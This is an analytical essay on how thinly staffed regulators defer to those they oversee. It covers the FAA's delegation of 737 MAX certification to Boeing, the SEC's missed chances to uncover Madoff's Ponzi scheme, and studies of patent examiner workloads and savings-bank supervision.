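MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had experienced the same fault in the same plane and landed safely because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to switch off the power to the stabiliser. The investigators' accounts suggest that pilots could overcome the fault if someone recognised it, but Boeing had removed the description that would have helped them.

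### Pressure on delegates and specialists

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the general manager of the MAX programme knew about the survey but did not consider the problem significant. The figures are unlikely to be exaggerated, since the respondents were answering their own employer, but they do not measure how often pressure changed a finding.

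In August 2017 Boeing realised that an alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree was not working on most of the MAX fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert without telling the airlines or the FAA. The alert was not safety-critical, but it was part of the approved design, so it had to work. Boeing had no duty to report the ten-second simulator result, but the planes with the faulty alert did not match their certificate.

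Boeing also appealed to the FAA's senior managers when the agency's specialists disagreed with the company. The House committee reports that managers overruled specialists in Boeing's favor on rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. An FAA employee said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

The FAA's own survey of its aviation safety staff, carried out in late 2019 and early 2020, supports this complaint. Among respondents in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff surveyed replied, and people with grievances may have been more likely to do so. Among all respondents, 71% believed their immediate manager supported safety, so the distrust was mainly of senior leaders.

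The Boeing 787's batteries show what could happen when FAA managers ignored a specialist. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, said in the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, that a colleague had warned management that a lithium-ion battery without a fireproof enclosure could cause an uncontrolled fire. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. According to Collins, the repairs included the vented steel box his colleague had originally proposed.

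These disputes come closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than most of what happened at the Minerals Management Service, because a company sought a particular decision and senior officials granted it. With MCAS, however, the specialists who should have judged the redesign did not know about it, so managers had no objection from them to overrule.

### The case for delegation

After the crashes, the Transportation Secretary appointed a special committee of experts. In January 2020 it backed delegation, citing aviation's safety record. US airlines had suffered one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The committee also reported that everyone it asked across the industry said a completely new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly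 incorrect", because a new certificate would have required Boeing to meet modern rules on crew alerts and other features.

The safety record is better evidence for delegation in general than for ODA. The FAA fully introduced ODA only in 2009, and many of the planes flying in the following decade had been approved under the older arrangement. The agency certified both the 787 and the MAX under ODA and later grounded them.

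The practical argument for delegation is stronger. If Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent half their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 750 full-time engineers, more than thirty times as many as the Seattle office had. The FAA would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the manufacturers, and they would start out knowing less about Boeing's designs than the people they replaced. Regulators around the world delegate for these reasons.

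The history of MCAS partly supports this defence. Boeing's representatives asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016, well before the crashes. They had the expertise to notice both problems, which FAA employees without daily access to the project might have missed.

### Delegation, oversight or concealment

Boeing withheld important information, described MCAS in a way intended to limit scrutiny, and did not report the redesign to the office responsible for it. The joint review thought that FAA technical staff who knew all the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower other flight controls. That judgement benefits from hindsight, and the FAA test pilots who knew about the redesign apparently did not draw that conclusion. But no one at the FAA, including these pilots, knew about all three of the simulator result, the redesign and the single-sensor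 question.

The FAA's rules allowed much of the concealment, so concealment cannot be the whole explanation. Boeing did not have to share the simulator result, and the representatives did not have to report their concerns, even though the agency relied on them to monitor Boeing's work on its behalf. A former Boeing safety engineer told the *Seattle Times* that delegates under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check no longer existed.

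The main fault therefore lay in how the FAA supervised its delegates. It left the safety documents on a new and poorly understood feature to Boeing, and it had nobody in charge of the whole certification who could combine what its three offices knew. Sanctions were also weak. In 2015 the agency settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations against Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015. The FAA rarely removed individual delegates, and in one case took more than three years to do so.

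The House committee attributes the extent of delegation on the MAX to a shortage of FAA staff. That is plausible, but the FAA also wanted to delegate more as a matter of policy. In 2012, Congress told it to work with industry on its certification processes. The FAA then set up an advisory committee co-chaired by the agency and Boeing, and used its recommendations to expand ODA, the delegation program, so industry helped design the system that made a small FAA office seem sufficient.

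More reviewers might not have been enough. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that the FAA had spent 200,000 hours certifying the plane. At 1,600 hours a year, that is more than five years of work by 24 engineers, yet the agency still approved its batteries. A larger Seattle office would have helped most if its engineers had spoken directly to the representatives, and if managers had listened when those engineers objected.

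### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed how the FAA delegates but kept ODA. The act restored part of the older system by requiring the FAA to approve each member of a company's unit itself and assign safety advisers to communicate with them directly. The FAA could not delegate work on safety-critical features until it had checked the company's assumptions about human behavior, such as how quickly a pilot would react. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and required companies to adopt formal safety management systems.

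All this created more work for the Seattle office. The inspector general found in February 2021 that the office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers. Congress had told the FAA to review its workforce by 22 September 2021 and deal with any shortage of expertise. According to the Senate committee's 2021 report, the agency had still not finished in December and had not held the annual survey of its safety culture that the act required. The offshore drilling regulator had faced a similar problem after Deepwater Horizon.

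Pressure on delegates also continued. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, said his job had been both to prepare engines to pass conformity tests and to conduct the tests on the FAA's behalf. In late 2021, the manager of the Seattle office was investigating cases of undue pressure at Boeing.

The act also established an expert panel, which published its report in February 2024. Three members described the panel's work at a hearing that April, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). The panel had interviewed 250 Boeing employees at six sites and read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. Its members, who included a victim's brother and people from the industry, made 53 recommendations without dissent. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's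 chair, said that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that interference was still occurring. Senator Ted Cruz argued that ODA was important to safety and American competitiveness, and warned Congress against rushing to legislate before the FAA had finished carrying out existing laws.

The month before that report appeared, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. The accident concerned how Boeing built the plane, so it raised questions about the FAA's factory inspections more than its design approvals. The agency limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. A few weeks later Boeing was still seeking a safety exemption to bring the next MAX model into service with a known defect, but it withdrew the request under pressure.

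### Authority restored and approvals delayed

In 2019 the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA found comparable production problems over eight months. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates again.

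The alternating weeks were a useful test because both sides were checking planes from the same production system. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had good reason to be thorough. Both sides could also have reached similar results while missing the same defects. The decision covers final checks on finished planes, not the kind of design findings that Boeing's representatives made on MCAS.

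Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said inspectors would now have more time to find defects earlier in production, as Funk reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026). This is a reasonable use of scarce staff if the inspectors do move to that work. The FAA had meanwhile raised the production limit in stages to 47 planes a month. News reports of the July decision do not give the number of engineers in the Seattle office in 2026, so it is unclear whether the agency's capacity has grown with Boeing's output.

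The FAA became much slower to approve new designs. The MAX 8 first flew in 2016 and was certified in March 2017, less than fifteen months later. The MAX 7, a shorter version, first flew in March 2018, but the FAA did not approve it until 3 August 2026, more than eight years later (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). The agency approved the larger MAX 10 that October, after what Werner calls a five-year wait (*FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, 2026). The first MAX 10 delivery is due in 2027.

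A shortage of FAA staff may have contributed to these delays, but the available evidence points to other causes too. The FAA had grounded the MAX, the pandemic intervened, and Boeing had to solve technical problems and adapt to new certification procedures. The FAA required new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system that would not overheat before it approved the MAX 7. The MAX 10's approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, as Ryan reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). At least part of the extra time therefore went into changes to the aircraft, so a backlog alone does not explain the delays.

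## The Securities and Exchange Commission and Bernard Madoff

In December 2008 the New York broker Bernard Madoff confessed to running a fraud that senators later put at $50 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American securities markets, had received six substantive complaints about his investment business since 1992. Its staff had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to the business without finding the fraud. Boeing held most of the information that the FAA lacked about the 737 MAX, but the SEC could have checked Madoff's claims with independent record-keepers. Its staff came close to doing so several times.

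The SEC's inspector general explained the failure in OIG-509, a 457-page report from August 2009. Kotz (2009) summarised it for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. His office had searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. It also hired consultants to review the 2004 and 2005 examinations, and their findings appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

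### How the fraud worked and what the SEC could do

The operator of a Ponzi scheme pays investors supposed profits out of money that investors have put in. The scheme lasts only while new deposits cover withdrawals.

Madoff also ran a genuine and well-known market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares. Much of the money for his other business came through feeder funds, which collected it from investors and passed it to him. He sent the funds statements listing share and option trades that he had not made.

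The SEC could examine a firm or open an enforcement investigation. Its examiners inspected firms' records and questioned their managers, sometimes in response to a tip. In an investigation, staff of the Division of Enforcement could take formal testimony and recommend charges. Both groups could ask outsiders for records. The most useful sources were the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each broker holds, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body that collected daily data on its members' trades.

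### The first inquiry, in 1992

The first complaint concerned Avellino & Bienes, an unregistered firm that offered "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and learned that the firm had placed all the money with Madoff, who claimed to have gone years without a loss.

Enforcement staff nevertheless concentrated on Avellino & Bienes. One SEC attorney on the case was in his first job after law school and had never heard of Madoff. Another person involved recalled that an examiner appointed in the case had found more money than investors were claiming, so the investigators "were satisfied" that it was not a Ponzi scheme. The customers were repaid, but Kotz observed that the staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff could have taken the money from other clients.

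Examiners also visited Madoff to verify that he was holding Avellino & Bienes's securities in the proper accounts at DTC, according to the SEC's report of the visit. Madoff supplied the DTC records, and the examiners did not ask DTC for its own copy. His paperwork was poor evidence. Carrier Management (2013) describes how his staff altered old Avellino & Bienes statements. In one case, they asked to change a money transfer into a General Motors dividend because it would look less suspicious. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that a direct request to DTC would have exposed the fraud in 1992.

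### Markopolos's arithmetic

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to offer a product like Madoff's. He began studying Madoff's returns in late 1999. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he told a House committee that he suspected fraud within five minutes and proved it mathematically in less than four hours.

Madoff called his strategy a "split-strike conversion". He said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies and sold call options, which would bring in income but give up any gains above a set price. He said he also bought put options, which would limit his losses if prices fell. Such a portfolio should roughly follow the stock market, with smaller rises and falls.

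Markopolos tested this description against a marketing document that listed monthly returns from 1993 to March 2000. Madoff reported losses in only 3 of the 87 months, while the S&P 500 share index fell in 28. A strategy that halved the frequency of losses would still have produced about 14 losing months on average. If the months were independent, the chance of three or fewer would be less than one in 4,000. The correlation between Madoff's returns and the index was 6%, but Markopolos would have expected about 50%.

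An extraordinary trader could still have produced these figures, but Markopolos's third argument did not depend on Madoff's skill. In less than half an hour, he looked up the number of S&P 100 index options on the Chicago exchange and found that there were too few to protect a portfolio as large as Madoff's.

Markopolos proposed that either Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, or the returns were real and came from front-running, trading ahead of customers' large orders to profit from the price changes they cause. Front-running seemed plausible to him in 2000 and 2001, but he later dropped the idea when his colleagues' estimates of Madoff's assets grew so large that brokerage customers would have noticed the front-running.

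Markopolos gave the SEC's Boston office an eight-page submission in May 2000 and met its head of enforcement, who he thought did not understand any of it. He sent an expanded version in 2001 (in March according to Kotz, in October according to Markopolos). The New York office, which was responsible for Madoff's area, did not contact him after either submission.

In May 2001 the trade publication *MAR/Hedge* and the financial weekly *Barron's* also questioned Madoff's returns. Lori Richards, a former director of the SEC's examinations office, apparently believed that the *Barron's* article alone justified an examination. The office did not open one until more than two years later, after receiving other tips.

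### The Washington examination

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager whom SEC staff considered highly credible sent the examinations office a detailed complaint about Madoff, whom his firm had looked into in 1998 and 2003. He reported that trading volume on the Chicago exchange could not account for the options Madoff said he was using. He also pointed out that no independent firm held clients' assets and that Madoff's auditor was reportedly a related party.

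Examiners took no action for more than six months. In December 2003 the Division of Enforcement forwarded a separate tip about front-running, and the Washington office opened an examination that focused on it. Managers said the team chose this focus because front-running was its area of expertise. Some team members said they had not seen the hedge fund manager's complaint or all of its supporting documents.

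Madoff often claimed that he merely executed trades and gave no investment advice, although his client paperwork gave him discretion over the accounts. The examiners obtained a list of clients but did not contact any of them. They drafted a letter, dated 17 December 2003, asking NASD for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. Their managers then moved them to a review of mutual funds. Nobody returned to the Madoff examination or wrote a closing report.

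### The New York examination

In April 2004, SEC staff on a routine examination of another firm found internal emails about that firm's investment with Madoff. The firm's employees had worked out that he could not be trading his options on an exchange, because the volume there was too low, or privately, because he could not have found enough parties willing to take the other side. This reasoning filled the main gap in Markopolos's argument about options.

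The New York office took eight months to begin its examination because it was waiting for a particular examiner who supposedly understood options. It did not ask other SEC offices to lend it someone with that knowledge. That examination too concentrated on front-running, along with the improper allocation of winning trades to favoured accounts.

One examiner wrote down a question about who was selling Madoff the options. Madoff answered that he had stopped using options after January 2004, which contradicted the emails and the press articles, but the team did not pursue the subject. He also said that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15".

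Madoff told the team that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. In May 2005 the New York office asked Barclays for records and learned that Madoff had recently opened an account there, which had no recent transactions. Barclays added that its British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. The SEC did not contact the affiliate, and the examiners testified that their assistant director had not shared the reply with them.

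That same month, Madoff told the New York examiners that he had already given the Washington team the information they wanted. Neither office had known about the other's examination, and the Washington office had not entered its own in the SEC's tracking system. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz said that the examiners had been ready to confront Madoff with inconsistencies and that the embarrassment made it hard to keep the momentum. The Washington team then sent its papers to New York without conclusions or a list of open questions.

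By early June one examiner had concluded that Madoff was not front-running. The examiners still did not understand how he made money and proposed visiting the feeder funds. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff. The office closed the examination. The supervisor later said they had never found out the reason for Madoff's returns, and that he could not rule out other illegal conduct.

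### The enforcement investigation

In October 2005 Markopolos submitted a third version of his analysis, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which listed about 30 warning signs. He now called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The Boston office found the analysis convincing, and its head emailed the head of the New York office to stress its importance. Boston passed the case to New York because Madoff was there and the SEC was trying to stop its offices from hoarding cases. Kotz thought Boston would probably have uncovered the fraud if it had kept the case.

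The New York enforcement staff asked the examiners who had just finished examining Madoff for their opinion. In a November 2005 email chain (Lamore, Nee, Markopolos and others, 2005), the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that the informant, Markopolos, wanted to make money and lacked the team's detailed understanding of Madoff's operations. His colleague John Nee agreed that a Ponzi scheme did not seem likely. Yet Markopolos had told the enforcement staff in the same chain that the SEC's reward covered only insider-trading cases. In his submission, quoted in Skinner (2008), he also pointed out that he would get no reward for exposing a Ponzi scheme.

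Most of the investigation concerned whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the hedge funds had told their investors enough about him. The staff almost immediately caught him in lies but accepted his explanations as plausible. They asked NASD whether he had held options on a particular date, learned that he had held none, and did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to obtain documents from the European firms he supposedly traded with, but decided not to send it.

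In 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his DTC account number. According to Benefits Canada, he was convinced they were on to him and was "astonished" when they overlooked this evidence. Kotz called the lack of any outside check "perhaps the most egregious failure" of the investigation. Madoff had to register as an investment adviser that year, but the SEC did not examine his advisory business afterwards.

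The remaining two complaints came from unnamed sources. An informant wrote in October 2005 that he had withdrawn more than $5 million because he suspected a sophisticated scheme. In December 2006, a "concerned citizen" accused Madoff of mixing a wealthy client's assets with his firm's funds. The same person told the SEC chairman's office in March 2008 that Madoff kept two sets of records.

### The Inspector General's conclusions

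Kotz concluded that none of the SEC's examinations or investigations had properly tested whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He said the agency could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992 if it had followed up properly. The teams were relatively inexperienced, planned poorly and accepted implausible answers.

The SEC's inspector general found no evidence that anyone who worked on the cases had a financial or other inappropriate connection with the Madoff family that influenced the work. His office looked closely at Eric Swanson, an assistant director in the examinations office who later married Madoff's niece, and did not find that the relationship had affected the examinations. It also did not find that senior officials had tried to influence the examinations or interfered with the staff. These findings are evidence against the kind of capture many people suspected,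 in which a firm obtains leniency through favours or through an agency's leadership.

The failed examinations also did harm by reassuring investors. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some invested because of it. One experienced hedge fund investor told Kotz that he had seen Markopolos's complaint, assumed that the SEC must have checked it, and so felt sure that Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme.

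### How much work the decisive check required

The consultants checked the statements Madoff sent to feeder funds against records from outside bodies. On 26 January 2005 his account at DTC held 90,200 shares in a sample of 14 large companies. His trade confirmations for a single feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, almost 400 times as many.

They also obtained NASD data for a few days in March 2005, of the kind that the Washington examiners had planned to request. For every stock and day they checked, the trades listed for one feeder fund manager totalled two to twelve times the volume that Madoff's whole firm had reported. On 14 March, for example, the statements showed 1,643,600 Oracle shares bought and sold, while the firm had reported about 136,850. The SEC could obtain such data, which feeder funds and their auditors could not see without special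 legal authority.

The consultants had the advantage of hindsight. Madoff had also told the examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, so missing trades in American data would not have immediately proved fraud. The consultants replied that the early European market in American shares was far too thin for the volumes he claimed. They could not verify his options trading because the data were incomplete, and foreign institutions might have held his US Treasury bills. Still, any examiner would have struggled to dismiss a discrepancy of 400 to one.

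At the Senate hearing, Kotz agreed that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the scheme. The examiners had feared that they would receive more data than they could read, but he said there would have been very little, because Madoff was not making the trades. Even a badly overloaded team would have had time to check one day's holdings in a few companies.

### Headcount, expertise and Madoff's reputation

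The SEC was short of examiners. Khuzami and Walsh's *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure* (2009) reports that about 790 examination staff covered some 11,300 investment advisers, 8,000 mutual funds and 5,000 brokers. That is one examiner for every 31 firms and funds. The SEC's *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009) puts the staff for advisers and mutual funds alone at just over 400, or one for about every 48. The Minerals Management Service was about as thinly staffed in the Gulf.

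This shortage affected the Madoff examinations. The Washington team abandoned its examination to work on mutual funds, and the New York team waited months for one specialist. The Washington team's branch chief was promoted and never replaced, and the New York team never had a branch chief, so junior examiners spent long periods on site without supervision.

Kotz told the senators that resources were "a factor", but that the SEC had spent years examining and investigating Madoff. Many of the junior staff had worked hard. He said that more people would not have solved the problem if they had also failed to do the appropriate things. The SEC's leaders put more weight on resources, but they were asking Congress for money at the time.

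Lack of expertise explains more of the failure. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that Markopolos doubted anyone at the SEC except one person in Boston understood Madoff's strategy. He was an angry witness and probably exaggerated. An examiner could have compared two lists of shares without understanding options, as long as she knew that DTC kept such a list and that she should not get it from Madoff. The SEC did have some of the necessary expertise. Managers acknowledged that its investment adviser specialists would have known to verify who held the assets, but nobody asked them to help.

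Madoff's reputation made his answers more persuasive. He sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to become the next SEC chairman. He became angry when they asked for documents he did not want to provide. Kotz thought many people could not believe that Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme. This resembles Kwak's "cultural capture", in which regulators trust people of higher status. But some of the junior examiners wanted to continue, and their supervisors stopped them.

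Supervisors also had reasons to end an examination early. Kotz said the agency put too much emphasis on the number of examinations completed each year, and examiners who asked for more time at Madoff's firm were told to move on to the next one. Such targets result partly from low staffing, since a few hundred people can cover thousands of firms only by finishing each examination quickly. A supervisor who contacted the feeder funds also risked being blamed for a run on an innocent firm, while a question left unanswered would probably go unnoticed.

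A shortage of staff is a good explanation for why the examinations started late and ended early, but a poor one for why enforcement staff who had Madoff's account number at the Depository Trust Company did not contact it. The private firms that had declined to invest with Madoff noticed the same warning signs, though they had no power to demand records. They were deciding whether to risk their own money, and they considered whether his whole story made sense instead of working through a checklist.

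### The reforms

Kotz made 58 recommendations, according to International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*. The examinations office accepted all 37 addressed to it. The most relevant change, and one of the cheapest, was a new requirement that Khuzami and Walsh described to the Senate: examiners had to routinely verify assets and account information with third parties, such as the firms holding the assets.

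The SEC also tried to gain expertise. It advertised six posts for senior specialised examiners and received more than 380 applications, partly because the job market in finance was weak after the crisis. About a third of its examiners enrolled in a course to become certified fraud examiners. The Division of Enforcement created five specialist units, including one for asset managers, and planned to move 40% of its managers to investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC names 6 to head new investigative units* reports that it had appointed heads for the units by January 2010.

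The same announcement named the head of a new Office of Market Intelligence, which would sort and follow up the hundreds of thousands of tips the SEC received each year. A central system like this could have connected the six complaints about Madoff. A staff member assigned to the later case told the SEC's inspector general that they had known about both recent examinations but not about the 1990s Ponzi inquiry.

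Markopolos sent the SEC three versions of his submission with no prospect of a reward for exposing a Ponzi scheme, because the SEC could then reward only tips about insider trading. The SEC asked Congress for the power to reward people who reported any significant securities violation, and Congress created this whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme gives outsiders a stronger reason to do analysis like his, but the SEC still needs staff who can recognise a good submission.

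Early enforcement figures are weak evidence that the reforms worked. Khuzami and Walsh reported that the SEC had filed 45 actions involving Ponzi schemes or similar payments between January and September 2009, a significant increase on the year before. The agency had also sought 57 emergency restraining orders since late January, compared with 25 in the same period of 2008. But Ponzi schemes often collapse in a financial crisis because many investors want their money back at once, so some of the increase may have come from schemes that were already failing. Most of the reforms were also too new to have had much effect.

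## Patents, savings banks and factory pollution: measured effects of thinner review

The Minerals Management Service, the FAA's Seattle office and the SEC's Madoff examiners are well documented because their work ended in disaster. Cases chosen for their bad outcomes can show how a thinly staffed regulator comes to defer, but not how often it does. If four in five regulators are short of staff, about four in five disasters will happen under a short-staffed regulator even if staffing makes no difference. Investigators also look for weaknesses after an accident and usually find some, while few people study overstretched offices whose approvals all turned out well.

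Regulators tend to send their staff to the firms that worry them most, so comparing heavily and lightly supervised firms can make supervision look harmful. A fair test requires scrutiny to change for a reason unrelated to the firms. Economists found such changes in the promotion rules of the US patent office and in the relocation of a savings-bank supervisor, and created them in two experiments with factories in Gujarat, India.

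### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, and examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide which applications deserve one. An examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on each application, reading it, searching earlier patents and publications for the same idea, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the application qualifies, so she must grant it unless she can set out a reason to refuse, which takes far more work than granting it.

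The patent office gives examiners more hours per application in complicated fields and fewer as they become more senior, with each promotion cutting the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used this rule to compare each examiner with herself at different stages of her career. Their study covered nearly 9,000 examiners and about 1.16 million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a newly promoted examiner should not receive easier ones.

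| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same rise, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
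| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after every promotion. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the time they were allotted per application fell by about half, and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the estimate accounts for experience. The average grant rate over the period was 68%.

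Promotion changes more than the hours allotted, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for other explanations. Examiners' grant rates eventually fell as they stayed in a grade, and after nine years at GS-14 the rate was more than five points below its level on arrival. If examiners simply became more lenient with age, the rate would have kept rising between promotions. Examiners probably learn to build a refusal faster while in a grade, and then the next promotion cuts their time again. Higher pay does not explain the pattern either, because examiners also get raises within a grade.

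Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in grants. The last two promotions allow an examiner to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, and she might then work less. But the grant rate also rose after the earlier promotions, which don't bring that freedom. Refusals for obviousness fell most, and these take longest because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. That fits a shortage of time better than laziness, though supervisors may also have informally relaxed their checks on people they had promoted.

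To find out whether the extra patents were weaker, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. For 44% of these inventions, both foreign offices allowed a patent. That rate was seven percentage points lower for patents an examiner granted at grade GS-14 than for those the same examiner had granted at GS-7. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker, since adding patents lowers average quality only if the added ones are worse than the rest. However, foreign decisions are only a rough measure of quality, and a patent can be weaker than average and still be valid.

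According to a review of the research, published on the legal site Jotwell, rushed examiners were more likely to allow an invalid patent than to reject a valid one, and applicants were no more likely to appeal against rushed examiners' rejections than other examiners'.

Frakes and Wasserman calculated that the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7. The office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The lower grant rate implies 54 grants and 46 refusals per 100 applications. An examiner who refused 46 at GS-7 would refuse about 27 at GS-14 on the larger estimate and 36 on the smaller one, so halving her hours would eliminate two to four of every ten refusals. The hypothetical office of ten reviewers falls within this range, since it lost one in three of its catches when it halved its reviews.

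IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports the professors' estimate that doubling examination times would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. According to Jotwell, the extra work would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent application and litigation costs.

This comes close to testing whether the same reviewer becomes stricter when she has more time, a result that would identify capacity as the cause of leniency. Industry pressure is a poor explanation for the jumps, since applicants have no evident reason to press an examiner harder in the week after her promotion. The share of applications from large companies also stayed flat from GS-11 upwards. The patent office's own financial motive cannot explain the jumps either. In a reform proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy research group,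 Frakes and Wasserman argued that the office's fee schedule gives it a reason to grant patents when its income falls short, but the fees do not change when one examiner moves up a grade.

The patent office was both lenient and slow. An applicant could wait several years for a decision on which an examiner spent nineteen hours. Managers checked examiners' output against a quota every two weeks, whereas American drug reviewers work towards a deadline for each application. The quota discouraged examiners from spending longer on a difficult application, however long it had already waited.

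### Savings banks without supervisors

Patent examiners judge inventions that already exist, but a regulator that supervises a business also influences what the business does next. A chance event in American politics allowed two Federal Reserve economists to measure that influence.

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed them to make riskier property investments. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, and the one for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had been trying to get it moved to Dallas since the 1950s. In 1983 the national board agreed, citing Dallas's airport, and ordered the move "as rapidly as possible".

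The relocation packages were meagre. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Nearly all of the remaining 11 were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors were left to split a territory of 550,000 square miles with almost 500 thrifts. Later in the savings and loan crisis, up to three thrifts per supervisor was considered normal.

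The district also had examiners, who worked for the national board and mostly kept their jobs. They read a thrift's accounts and checked technical compliance, but only the supervisors had the discretion to judge what its loans were worth or order it to correct anything. The district therefore lost most of the people who could interpret the examiners' findings and act on them. The move also disrupted the examiners' work, and the number of examinations did not recover until 1986.

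The loss of staff makes a good natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the thrifts. A government survey before the move found no clear support or opposition among them. Kandrac and Schlusche focused on the district's federally chartered thrifts, of which there were about 170, because such thrifts followed nearly identical rules nationwide. Any difference between these thrifts and those in other districts should therefore come from supervision rather than regulation.

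The affected thrifts increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about seven percentage points relative to the others. Many had so little capital that modest losses on these investments would have brought them close to insolvency. The affected thrifts also grew much faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look larger.

Kandrac and Schlusche tested whether their results were due to the Texas property boom and bust, which would have hurt thrifts under any supervisor. The results held for thrifts throughout the district, and similar commercial banks in the same area but under a different supervisor did not show the same pattern.

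*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) concludes that weaker oversight made thrifts more likely to fail and their failures more expensive. Insolvent thrifts stayed open longer, and more of their bad assets ended up with the government fund that insured deposits.

The delay in closing insolvent thrifts helped their owners, because a company that is already operating can carry on until the regulator acts. A company that needs a permit loses money while it waits. An overloaded regulator therefore seems strict with permit applicants and lenient with existing businesses, even if the same few people handle both.

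Restaffing was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983. In 1986 the national board's chairman brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's presentation slides. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* describes this as a blitz of intensive examinations. An early draft of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), reports that the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived. This strengthens the case that reduced supervision had caused it, since the thrifts changed their behavior both when the supervisors left and when replacements came.

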